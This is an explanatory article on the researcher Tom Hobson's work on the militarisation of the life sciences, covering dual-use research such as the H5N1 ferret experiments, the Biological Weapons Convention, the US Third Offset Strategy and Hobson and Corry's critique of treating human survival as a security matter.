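# Tom Hobson on the militarisation of science and dual-use life sciences research

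## Who is Tom Hobson, and what does it mean to militarise the life sciences?

Tom Hobson is a researcher in international relations and in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and their science and technology shape each other. Hobson has worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hobson studies how armed forces and security institutions imagine the future of technology, especially biology, and how those visions affect research and the dangers it creates.

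Civil and military science are hard to keep apart in biology. Research on how a virus spreads may help prevent a pandemic, but someone with hostile aims may also learn from the results. The main treaty against biological weapons allows states to handle dangerous organisms for defence. Much therefore depends on who funds the work, what they expect from it and what other governments believe about their motives.

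### Career and published work

In an undated interview with CSER, Hobson described a first degree at Glasgow in the history and politics of Central and Eastern Europe, followed by jobs in corporate sales, English teaching and charity fundraising. Hobson's dissertation for a part-time master's degree in global security, also at Glasgow, covered the rise of biometrics (bodily measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints or iris scans) in warfare during the War on Terror. Hobson recalled coming to think during the master's that technologies are more than tools, because they embody the political circumstances and the preferences of the people who make them.

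Hobson then took a doctorate at the University of Bath, with a thesis on the Third Offset Strategy, a US defence programme announced in 2014 to keep a military lead over China and Russia through new technology. In it, Hobson examines how a shared vision of future war takes hold inside the Department of Defense and leads it to favour some projects over others. The thesis covers US defence technology broadly, and Hobson turned to biology at CSER, setting out to study what military and defence actors expect from biological technologies and how those expectations compare with scientists' ideas. Hobson also researched the politics of existential risk, including the politics of the academic field itself. Hobson has worked as a consultant on practical biosecurity projects and, according to an undated CSER profile, contributed to BioRISC, a biosecurity research initiative at St Catharine's College,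 Cambridge.

In the interview, Hobson expressed far more interest in the social and technical drivers of a process than in how it may turn out, so readers should not expect the work to estimate how likely an engineered pandemic is. Hobson also distrusted talk of "disruptive technologies" and worried that advanced technology is just as likely to reproduce the inequality and environmental destruction of the societies that build it.

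Hobson's dated publications begin with advice to the British government. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) answered a Cabinet Office call for evidence on national resilience; Hobson was third of its eight named authors. The following year, he led the *Submission of evidence to the Cabinet Office enquiry on the biological security strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022), to which ten others from CSER, BioRISC and other universities contributed equally. According to CSER's summary, its main proposal was a central body to organise biosecurity in the UK.

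In February 2023, Hobson and Lalitha Sundaram, a colleague at CSER, published *Infographic*, which presented trends and governance in biological risk. Later that year, Hobson and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds published *Existential security*, the most theoretical of the publications, as a five-page article in *Global Policy*. *Existential security* responded to the scholar Nathan Sears, who had proposed that security policy should protect humanity as a whole and not only the state.

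The longest item is *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), an edited book of 23 chapters by researchers in the field. Hobson wrote the introduction with SJ Beard, and a chapter with Beard, Rick Davies and Lara Mani on ParEvo, a method for groups to invent and compare branching stories about the future. In the introduction, Beard and Hobson contrast two kinds of story about catastrophe. In the first, as in old flood myths, a single disaster strikes from outside and someone with foreknowledge survives. In the second, harm builds slowly inside the social and technical systems people have made. The editors think the first kind makes a better story, but they want the field to take the second more seriously. That preference fits an interest in defence institutions, where danger can grow out of ordinary funding and planning with no one obviously to blame and no single date when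 it began.

Hobson was a Postdoctoral Research Associate at CSER in 2024, according to the contributors' note in the anthology, and is listed as a Research Associate on an undated CSER staff list. Hobson's position at the end of 2026 is unclear. The anthology appears to be Hobson's latest publication.

Hobson does not appear to have published a full-length study of the militarisation of biology. The phrase comes from an undated profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which describes work focused on "understanding and mapping the militarisation of emerging technologies, particularly biological technologies". This is a research aim and does not establish that armed forces have militarised biology, or how far, or in which countries. The thesis comes closest to a sustained study of militarisation, while the UK submissions come closest to biology, so readers have to make some of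 the connection between the two themselves.

A similar surname can also mislead. Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology, is a different person.

### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is done for civilian or peaceful ends, but its results or methods could also be used for weapons or other harm. Minehata and Revill (2010) distinguish a narrower sense of the term, military or civil use, from a broader one, peaceful or malicious use. An army that develops a vaccine for its soldiers puts biology to a military use that is also peaceful, while a private poisoner puts it to a civil use that is malicious. Much of the confusion in debates about military biology comes from mixing up these two senses and assuming that military researchers have bad intentions or that university researchers have good ones.

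The best-known dispute concerns H5N1 bird flu. By 2012 the virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. One team in Rotterdam and another in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily, so they altered it in the laboratory until it travelled through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the standard stand-in for people, but as a chapter in Beard and Hobson's anthology points out, the experiments did not directly measure spread among people.

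Both teams had a public health reason for the work and received funding from the US National Institutes of Health, a civilian agency. In December 2011 a US government advisory board nonetheless asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Many virologists objected that surveillance teams needed those details to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the papers were revised, and both journals published them within months. The Dutch government had also required the Rotterdam team to obtain an export licence before sending its manuscript abroad.

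Both sides understood the science. In a later essay, *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, the virologist Wendy Barclay argues that tracing the steps by which an animal virus might adapt to humans can help health authorities prepare, but accepts that engineering dangerous viruses brings security risks. The benefit and the hazard come from the same knowledge, which is why it has been so hard to write a rule that simply separates good experiments from bad ones.

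Timing also affected how people received the news. Cañada (2013), in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, places the "mutant flu" controversy in the context of more than two decades of alarm over Ebola and HIV, then SARS, new strains of influenza and the anthrax attacks that followed 11 September 2001. By the time the ferret results appeared, experts had been warning of an imminent pandemic for years, and officials had become used to considering natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks together.

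### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which states agreed in 1972, is the main legal limit on the hostile use of biology. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It came into force on 26 March 1975, and Kiribati became its 189th party in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

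Article I contains the basic rule, which Wain-Hobson quotes in *Virus Research of Concern*. Each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins. The ban covers only types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so microbiology laboratories may still hold agents for peaceful work. The article separately bans equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

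Whether work breaches the treaty therefore depends on its purpose, and the treaty lists no forbidden microbes or techniques. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a state that grows far more than any vaccine trial could need is in breach, even if the strain and method are identical. This wording does not restrict medicine, and it covers techniques that nobody had imagined in 1972, so the parties need not amend the treaty each time biology advances. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, defend the definition on this ground and call it "resilient and future-proof".

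That is a sound defence of the definition, but the definition still has to be enforced. An inspector can see microbes and equipment but not intentions, and the BWC has no inspectorate. Governments have to infer purpose from the scale and secrecy of the work, the choice of organism and the state's reputation. Article I also does not mention research, so early work can proceed a long way before anyone could confidently call it weapons development.

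The inference is hardest to make about defensive work. The word "protective" allows states to prepare against biological attack, and that preparation can look much like weapons development. Scientists need the pathogen to test a vaccine, and they may want to reproduce part of a threat to judge how serious it is. In the late 1990s the US Central Intelligence Agency commissioned a replica of a Soviet germ bomblet and tests of how it would work, without live agents. The US government regarded the project as defensive, but critics thought that building a delivery device breached Article I whatever the reason. The wording of the article gives some support to both positions.

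Mistaken readings have had serious consequences. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it, partly because Soviet officials wrongly believed that American biodefence was a cover for offensive work. The programme had other causes too, but the belief shows how a permitted activity in one country can contribute to a forbidden one in another.

The parties have no dependable way of settling such suspicions. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the treaty and called a formal consultative meeting, which took place in September. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts that the states present reached no consensus on the merits of the charge. In October Russia took a complaint to the UN Security Council and proposed a resolution to set up an investigative commission, but the Council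 did not adopt the resolution. When states cannot agree, even a cynical accusation can circulate for years without an authoritative answer. Their failure to agree in this case is not evidence that Russia's allegations had substance.

### Militarisation and securitisation

People who worry about security and the life sciences often confuse militarisation with securitisation. Militarisation happens when military aims, money and expectations come to shape a field of science or technology, including which questions attract funding and what counts as a useful result. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the life sciences, this means that research itself is presented as the danger and comes under more security controls.

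Militarisation need not produce weapons. The Cipher Brief's *The threat from biological weapons* lists military research into biologically synthesised explosives, cyborg insects and neuroscience, none of which is a germ weapon in the ordinary sense. It asks whether such work might erode the general prohibition on biological weapons when no transparent system exists to verify compliance. If defence ministries come to treat biology as one more source of military advantage, the special revulsion at biological warfare may weaken without any state breaking a rule.

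According to an annotated bibliography by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), the weapons specialists Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in October 2025 that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes. Their argument is a good reason not to infer an arms race from military interest in biology. It is still compatible with a milder claim, closer to Hobson's stated interest, that defence money and expectations can redirect a research agenda without anyone deciding to build a weapon.

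The same bibliography includes a clear example of securitisation: the American biodefence specialist Robert Kadlec wants governments to treat the spread of high-containment laboratories, and of opaque state-linked research, as a security problem as well as a medical or scientific one. The law has moved in a similar direction. According to the International Bar Association's *Blurred lines*, the European Union added sequencing tools to its export control list during the Covid-19 pandemic, and China's Biosecurity Law introduced central approval and reporting for research on pathogens. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) described an American system in which export controls, visa policies and guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA apply alongside ordinary rules on workplace safety and animal welfare. The rules are still changing, and the Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy,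 US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026) covered researchers' responses to new US guidance on high-risk life sciences research.

The term "securitisation" fits best where an appeal to an extreme threat persuades people to accept restrictions, secrecy or powers they would otherwise have resisted. Not every control qualifies. A licence form may be routine, and a laboratory needs locks whether or not anyone has claimed that human survival is at stake.

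Each process can occur without the other. The H5N1 experiments began as civilian health research, with no military setting the research question, and officials then handled the results as a security matter. In the Third Offset Strategy, by contrast, defence planners treated new technology as an opportunity rather than a threat. But the two processes can also reinforce each other. Fear of another state's laboratories can be used to justify a larger biodefence budget, which puts more scientists to work on dangerous organisms. Rivals who cannot see inside those scientists' laboratories then have a new reason for fear.

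The remedies therefore differ. Licensing and DNA screening can stop an unauthorised buyer but do little to restrain a defence ministry, whose scientists are usually authorised. Taking defence money out of a university department would reduce military influence over its research, but a published method for altering a virus would remain just as useful to a hostile reader.

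## How do military visions of the future shape research?

Armed forces must choose which research to fund long before they know what war they will fight, so they base the choice on a picture of what that war will be like. In his doctoral thesis on the Third Offset Strategy, Hobson studies how people in the US Department of Defense form, sustain and extend such pictures.

Hobson's summary in his CSER interview appears to be the only public account of the thesis. It sets out a question and a theory but no findings, so the evidence has to come from other people's studies of the same programme.

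### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Hobson took the central concept, the "sociotechnical imaginary", from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, and at first applied it only to national projects. In 2015 Jasanoff widened it to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, point out that the newer wording lets researchers study groups inside or outside the state, such as a single ministry or a company.

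Under this definition, an imaginary must be shared, and an institution must act on it. A general's private hunch about robot armies therefore does not qualify, and neither does a popular film about them unless an institution takes up the idea. The future it describes must also be "desirable", so an imaginary includes a view of how the world ought to be, which in defence usually means a view of who ought to win.

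Applied to a defence ministry, the argument is that a group of people first agree on a likely enemy and on the kind of technology that would defeat it. They build this vision into committees, war games, strategies and budgets, until newcomers learn it as common sense. Officials then fund projects that fit the vision, working prototypes make it look realistic, and its supporters can ask for more money. Scholars in Hobson's field call this mutual reinforcement of vision and technology "co-production".

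### The Third Offset Strategy

The Third Offset is a good case for studying this process because its leaders talked openly about how they tried to change minds. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) reconstructed its history in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, written for the Pentagon's own history office and based mostly on interviews with the people involved. They do not use Jasanoff's theory, so their account is a more useful check on it.

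The main figure was Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014. He had earlier been at a think tank that helped run war games against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China. In January 2014 Work and Shawn Brimley published a report on preparing for war in a "robotic age". Work also watched a recorded talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped develop stealth technology, and found in it the story he needed for the plan. Kaminski explained that the United States had used nuclear weapons in the 1950s to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies, and had offset them again from the mid-1970s with stealth and precision weapons. Work's plan would be the third offset, this time against China and Russia.

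The story of the earlier offsets simplified the history. Gentile and colleagues note that nobody in the 1950s spoke of a "First Offset", and that nobody knows whether either offset would have worked, because the Soviet bloc never invaded Western Europe. They see the earlier offsets as a useful myth, like the regimental histories that give soldiers a sense of belonging. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told them that Work wanted to inspire people and let them "think outside the lines".

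Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, launched the initiative on 15 November 2014 with a memo and a speech. Artificial intelligence, machine learning, cyber capabilities and unmanned vehicles were the technologies that came up most often. Supporters wanted "overmatch", a military lead too large for an opponent to cancel out. Many in the Pentagon were unconvinced, and the White House still hoped for friendlier relations with China.

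Work therefore set up a quarterly panel of senior officials, usually 15 to 20 people from across the armed services and regional commands. A more junior group known as the Breakfast Club drafted its papers and set its agenda. A new office offered contracts to technology companies, many of which had little interest in selling to the military. Work also promoted war games. Greg Grant, one of his aides, told Gentile and colleagues that the games were meant to let players discover the need for new technology for themselves. In an interview with Small Wars Journal, one observer recalled that every conversation about new military capabilities began with the Third Offset.

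Work also understood the value of prototypes. According to War on the Rocks, he promised to "prepare as many demonstrations on advanced capabilities as we possibly can" so that the next administration could choose among them. This resembles the loop in Hobson's theory, since a demonstration both tests a device and builds support for the future in which the device would be useful.

The sums were large, but a small share of the whole defence budget. A December 2015 post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva compared the planned spending on autonomous weapons, robotics and related technology with Canada's entire military budget, roughly $16 billion. That is about 3% of the US defence budget, which the post put at around $550 billion. The request that reached Congress in February 2016 was smaller per year, at about $18 billion over five years.

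By 2018 the National Defense Strategy contained many of Work's ideas, and the panel and the Breakfast Club had wound down. Gentile and colleagues count this as a success in changing how the Pentagon thought, but say it is too early to tell whether the programme offset any Chinese or Russian capability. A more sceptical assessment from NDU Press (2018) argued that the military advantage of autonomy and artificial intelligence was "not obvious" and that the United States might not keep its lead in them. The Pentagon had committed itself to a view of future war well before anyone could show that it was right.

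### From defence technology to biology

Biology was not among the main technologies of the Third Offset, so the argument does not automatically apply to it. Hobson's project at CSER compares what defence actors and scientists expect from biology and examines how their ideas fit with the rules on safety and security, but Hobson does not appear to have published its results.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky, long-range research for the Pentagon. It opened a Biological Technologies Office in April 2014, before Work took office and seven months before Hagel's speech. The Third Offset therefore cannot have caused the agency's turn to biology, though the same concern with keeping a technological lead may have led to both.

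DARPA and its critics viewed the agency's Insect Allies programme very differently. The programme, announced in 2016, paid researchers to develop insects that would carry modified viruses to growing crops and alter the plants within a single season. DARPA said this would help protect the food supply from drought, disease or attack. In 2018 the geneticist Guy Reeves and four colleagues objected in the journal *Science* that other countries might see the programme as an attempt to develop biological agents and a means of delivering them. They asked why the project needed insects when farmers could spray their fields.

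DARPA imagined the technique's user as an American farmer facing a failed harvest, while its critics imagined a foreign government reading about insects that spread engineered viruses. As with other dual-use research, no one could tell from the technique alone which picture was right. University scientists were doing the work with DARPA's money, so the dispute was not simply between soldiers and scientists.

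Biologists can also shape the military's vision of the future, for example by promising a funding agency living factories or instant vaccines. Biegon and colleagues describe how small "vanguards" can spread their own visions until larger institutions adopt them, citing Stephen Hilgartner's work on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. Explaining the militarisation of biology therefore requires looking at what scientists offered as well as what the military asked for.

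### Does new technology disrupt anything?

Defence planners often call the technologies they hope for "disruptive". Hobson distrusted the word. He told CSER that new technology might even speed up problems "already endemic to the contexts that produce them", such as inequality and resource depletion. He added that humanity is not homogeneous, and that the harms and benefits of the present order fall very unequally.

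Hobson offered no data for this worry in the interview. The Third Offset fits it in one respect, because its supporters spoke of game-changing innovation but wanted to preserve an American lead that had existed since the Second World War. Biegon and colleagues also cite an argument by Raluca Csernatoni and Bruno Oliveira Martins that calling a weapon "disruptive" can change what armed forces do, beyond the effects of the weapon itself.

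The precision weapons of the 1970s and 1980s are a counterexample from the same history. They were supposed to secure American superiority, but by 2014 China and Russia had caught up in them, which is why Work wanted a third offset. The weapons had helped to unsettle the order they were built to protect. Hobson's claim is therefore more convincing about inequality and the use of resources than about the balance of power between states.

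### Cause or description?

A sceptic could doubt that the Third Offset's vision changed what the Pentagon did, since officials may have wanted certain weapons for other reasons and told a story about the future to justify them. Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014 and China was building up land in the South China Sea, so American strategy might have changed without Work. The Strategic Capabilities Office, one of the offices most closely associated with the Third Offset, dates from 2012. Gentile and colleagues write that the Third Offset might not have been the direct cause of the Pentagon's change of mind, though it almost certainly made a significant contribution.

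In their review, Biegon and colleagues explain why the literature on imaginaries seldom goes further. Most researchers ask how a course of action became possible, meaning how it came to seem normal and legitimate to the people who chose it. They do not test hypotheses about cause and effect. Their question is a fair one, but answering it cannot show how much money would have gone elsewhere if the vision had never caught on. Biegon and colleagues also find that researchers have paid too little attention to method and rely heavily on official speeches, strategies and memos.

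Public defence documents are a skewed sample. One of Work's aims for the Third Offset was to reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war. A scholar who studies only public statements may therefore describe the future the Pentagon wanted China to see.

Failed visions would be a better test, and "low-carbon warfare", in which armed forces would depend less on fossil fuels, is a British example. A 2025 article examined the small group in the UK Ministry of Defence that promoted it. Loughborough University's *Publications for Duncan Depledge* lists the article under Depledge, Santos and "Hobson, T", who is very probably Tom Hobson, given the subject and the theory.

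The researchers analysed 44 official documents from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 48 serving or retired officials and military personnel, according to Loughborough University's *Loughborough expert warns UK military must prepare*. Like Work, the group they studied had a new directorate, senior champions and demonstrations, including flights on sustainable fuel and trials of hybrid army vehicles. Depledge calls such demonstrations a "visitable future", because people can see and test them. Yet the vision remained far from the mainstream. Small teams held most of the expertise, and short-term pressures kept diverting money back to proven equipment that used a lot of fuel.

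So committees and prototypes are not enough to make a vision succeed. The case also shows a weakness in the concept of an imaginary. If scholars apply the term only to visions that an institution has adopted, imaginaries will always seem powerful because the failures are left out. The British study avoids this problem by following a vision while it was still struggling, although its authors found some interviewees through other interviewees and acknowledge that the sample may be biased.

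### Rivalry and protection

The simplest rival explanation is that states fund military technology, including biology, because their competitors do. The British case gives this some support. The Planetary Security Initiative's *The UK Ministry of Defence, “Low-Carbon Warfare,” and the struggle to construct* (2025) reports that immediate threats from Russia and China diverted attention and resources from low-carbon projects. American planners were also reacting to long-range missiles and air defences that Russia and China had already built, which would make it harder for US forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe.

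Rivalry explains why the Pentagon wanted an advantage, but not why Work looked for one in autonomous machines. Governments respond to what they believe is happening in a rival's laboratories, and those beliefs can be very wrong, as the Soviet Union's were about American biodefence. Outsiders can count very little in biology, so it is hard to separate competition from imagination. A useful test would be whether spending falls when a feared foreign programme turns out to be small. It should fall if rivalry was driving the budget, but if officials have become attached to a vision of future war, they will probably find another reason to continue.

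A different objection is that defence money buys protection for civilians as well as soldiers. In 2013 DARPA awarded the biotechnology company Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines based on messenger RNA, which instructs cells to make a chosen protein. Seven years later the company used messenger RNA in one of the first Covid-19 vaccines. Civilian agencies paid far more towards that vaccine, but DARPA backed the approach early, when few could be sure it would work. An account of militarisation that covers only the dangers is therefore incomplete. Still, a defence agency chooses which diseases to prioritise partly by considering its troops and possible attackers, and a health ministry with the same money might have chosen differently.

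Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires most of its projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the programme's successor to dual-use research. Some supporters want "dual-use by design", in which researchers plan a project from the start for both civil and military users. Rivalry is plainly part of the reason. In *War economy vs European Silicon Valley*, Mawdsley and Martins (2025) link the wider change in European defence to the war in Ukraine and to American disengagement. But they also find Europeans divided over what their defence industry should become, with an industrial war economy among the competing visions.

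The change would affect biologists when they apply for grants. A team studying a virus or a crop pest would have reason to describe a military user before it had any results, and it might choose a different organism or method to suit that user. Supporters can reply that civil research is already used in weapons, and that it is better to consider military uses early and openly than to discover them late. The funding's effect on what scientists study will be easier to judge than it was in the Pentagon, because researchers could compare the projects that win grants before and after the rule changes.

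## What goes wrong when human survival becomes a security matter?

Defence ministries usually justify their research by the safety of one country. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, thought this too narrow because some dangers could kill people everywhere. In September 2023, Hobson and Corry examined his alternative, which treated human survival as a security matter. They thought it was original but feared it would carry over the habits of national security.

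### Sears's proposal

Sears's 2020 article deals with dangers that come from human activity and could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Sears reasoned that security always means protecting something, which scholars call the "referent object", from threats to its survival. In national security the referent object is the state, and in "human security", which the United Nations popularised in the 1990s, it is the individual person. Sears found both approaches badly suited to a danger facing the whole species, and warned that the national one could increase it. For example, a government that fears a rival's doomsday weapon may build one too. Sears's alternative, "existential security", would make humankind the referent object.

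In another paper on technology, summarised in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears compared the "forces of destruction" that people now possess with their "modes of protection", such as armies and the balance of power. He concluded that the forces of destruction had outgrown these protections. For example, a virus that escapes in one country can reach others however strong their armies are.

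### How an issue becomes a security matter

Sears took his account of security from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars that includes Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word is itself an action, as making a promise is. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use any means necessary to stop it. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) sets out the usual steps. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers a referent object (the thing to be protected) and asks for extraordinary measures, and the attempt succeeds if an audience accepts it.

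Wæver's main example was Eastern Europe in the Cold War, where governments treated most contact with the West as a danger to the state. Western supporters of détente tried to persuade them to treat this contact as ordinary politics. In 1989 the appeal to security stopped working, partly because the ruling elites had lost confidence in it. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics". He also doubted that environmental damage belonged under security, because security has traditionally been a contest between opponents and most pollution is unintentional.

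Sears was therefore using the theory as a guide to action, whereas Wæver had used it largely as a warning. This was logical, since an account of how emergency measures win support is useful to anyone who wants to introduce them. But Sears then needed to show that the usual side effects would be absent or worth accepting.

Securitisation theory is limited because it leaves open whether a declared danger is real. For Wæver, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". Hobson and Corry do not estimate the likelihood of any catastrophe either. They object to the harm existential security might cause, which a reader still has to weigh against the harm it might prevent.

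### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry object that the word "humanity" suggests a single group with a single interest. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilisation often left others out, classing them as "savages" who belonged to nature. Today the word can hide how much more some people do than others to create extreme risks, and how much more exposed some are to them. In a pandemic, for instance, the country whose laboratory released the virus might also be the first to get a vaccine.

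In *Democratising Risk*, a chapter in the anthology Hobson edited with Beard, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask who decides what counts as an existential catastrophe. Most existential-risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide a disproportionate share of their funding. The field's best-known definition includes a permanent failure to reach advanced technology, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would disagree, and want surveys and public deliberation to find out. Their evidence is about researchers, not governments, but it supports the worry that a small group's values can be mistaken for everyone's.

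The objection is weaker against Sears himself. In another paper, he compared eight leading states by their capacity to threaten humankind through nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Only China, Russia and the United States met his standard for a great power, and he discussed their "differential responsibility". So one can seek to protect humanity as a whole and still say which governments endanger it most. Extinction would also kill everyone, so preventing it is one of the few aims that people with very different interests could share. But they would still have to agree on who gives up what. A ban on a type of experiment most disadvantages the countries that hoped to benefit from it, and an appeal to humanity does not settle whether anyone should compensate them.

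### Risks are not threats

Hobson and Corry use "threat" to mean a direct and looming cause of harm, such as an army massing at the border, and "risk" to mean the conditions that make harm possible. A government can end an emergency when the army withdraws. But conditions such as scientific knowledge or international travel persist, so a government that claims emergency powers against them has no obvious point at which to give those powers up. Hobson and Corry think Sears's framework treats risks as threats and so leads towards security measures that spread into everything.

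The distinction comes from Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), which used it differently. Corry argued that the politics of risk is not a form of securitisation. It has its own dangers, but it favours long-term precaution over emergency action. Morsut and Engen list resilience, preparedness and adaptation as its typical methods. Corry's position is compatible with the 2023 essay's if the trouble comes from mixing the politics of risk with the politics of security, that is, from using emergency powers against conditions that will never end. But in that case, managing catastrophic risks through ordinary laws and budgets is a fairly obvious alternative to existential security, and the essay does not develop it.

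The record on climate change suggests that frightening language does not automatically lead to emergency rule. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found that apocalyptic images of climate change rarely produced exceptional measures and more often supported routine risk management. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on a global scale has yet succeeded.

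Climate change is slow, however, and a sudden attack or outbreak may better show how frightened governments act. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, with its wide powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Badly run states may both use emergency powers and protect people poorly, so the study does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it gives reason not to assume that exceptional measures save lives.

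### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

For Hobson and Corry, the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers helped to found the study of existential risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

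The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

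Biology provides some of the main examples. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, deterring most people would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, and Bostrom treats each tenfold increase as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one tenfold step, so if the possibilities span three to six steps, the risk falls by between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are assumptions, but they are why Bostrom looks for a method that would stop almost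 every attacker.

That method is surveillance through a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers send police or a drone if necessary. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But new biological weapons might also tempt states to strike first, and watching its own citizens closely does not make a government less likely to start a war. Bostrom thinks preventing such wars would require a global authority able to restrain states.

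Hobson and Corry overstate Bostrom's position when they write that he advocates extensive exceptional measures. Bostrom claims that his hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance and global governance, which other reasons may outweigh. He warns that such a system could help despots, enforce conformity and let a bad world government entrench itself, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments.

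Some passages do bear out their concern. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for a dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else. He adds that if a biological black ball existed, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". A measure meant to protect humanity would then let the strongest state overrule the others, which is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

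The best reply to Hobson and Corry is that a society that waited for proof of a threat would act too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week and someone might work out a simple way to misuse it the next, while a surveillance system takes years to build. Most people who distrust the police would also accept more surveillance if it were truly the only way to save a city. But this reply depends on knowing that the measure is necessary, and the argument about timing asks governments to act before anyone can know. Hobson and Corry's point about limits is strongest here, because a government could use the same reasoning to justify almost any precaution.

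### Can security leave the state behind?

Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. Wæver's statement that "the concept of security refers to the state" supports them. The modern idea of security took shape from around 1940, when governments, above all in the United States, began to replace ministries of war with institutions of national security. It brought a habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". Hobson and Corry fear that people who set out to secure the planet will apply these practices on a larger scale and tacitly assume that something like a world state should be in charge.

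Sears's doctoral dissertation gives reason to worry about the opposite outcome, in which states do too little together. It examined attempts to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and efforts on artificial intelligence since 2014. Sears concluded that joint action depends mainly on agreement among the great powers, and that it fails when leaders fear one another more than they fear the common danger. He therefore shared Hobson and Corry's view that national security has a powerful hold on governments.

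Biological weapons fit Sears's account better than theirs, because an all-powerful global biosecurity regime is a long way off. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* describes a "profound mismatch" between what existing treaties forbid and what they can monitor.

Later work on existential security has moved back towards the state. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies the idea to nuclear weapons and argues that it will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. This supports Hobson and Corry's suspicion that national security is not obsolete, though Lewis-Jones treats it as something to work with. He also favours "common security", an idea from the 1982 Palme Commission in which rivals seek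 safety together rather than against each other. If rivals can do this, security policy does not always have to be directed against an enemy.

### A global security elite

In their conclusion, Hobson and Corry draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. If humanity needs securing, someone has to decide what counts as humanity and which emergency measures are needed to protect it. Hobson and Corry warn that these decisions could fall to "a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies. They note that liberal states have often justified wars as protecting human life.

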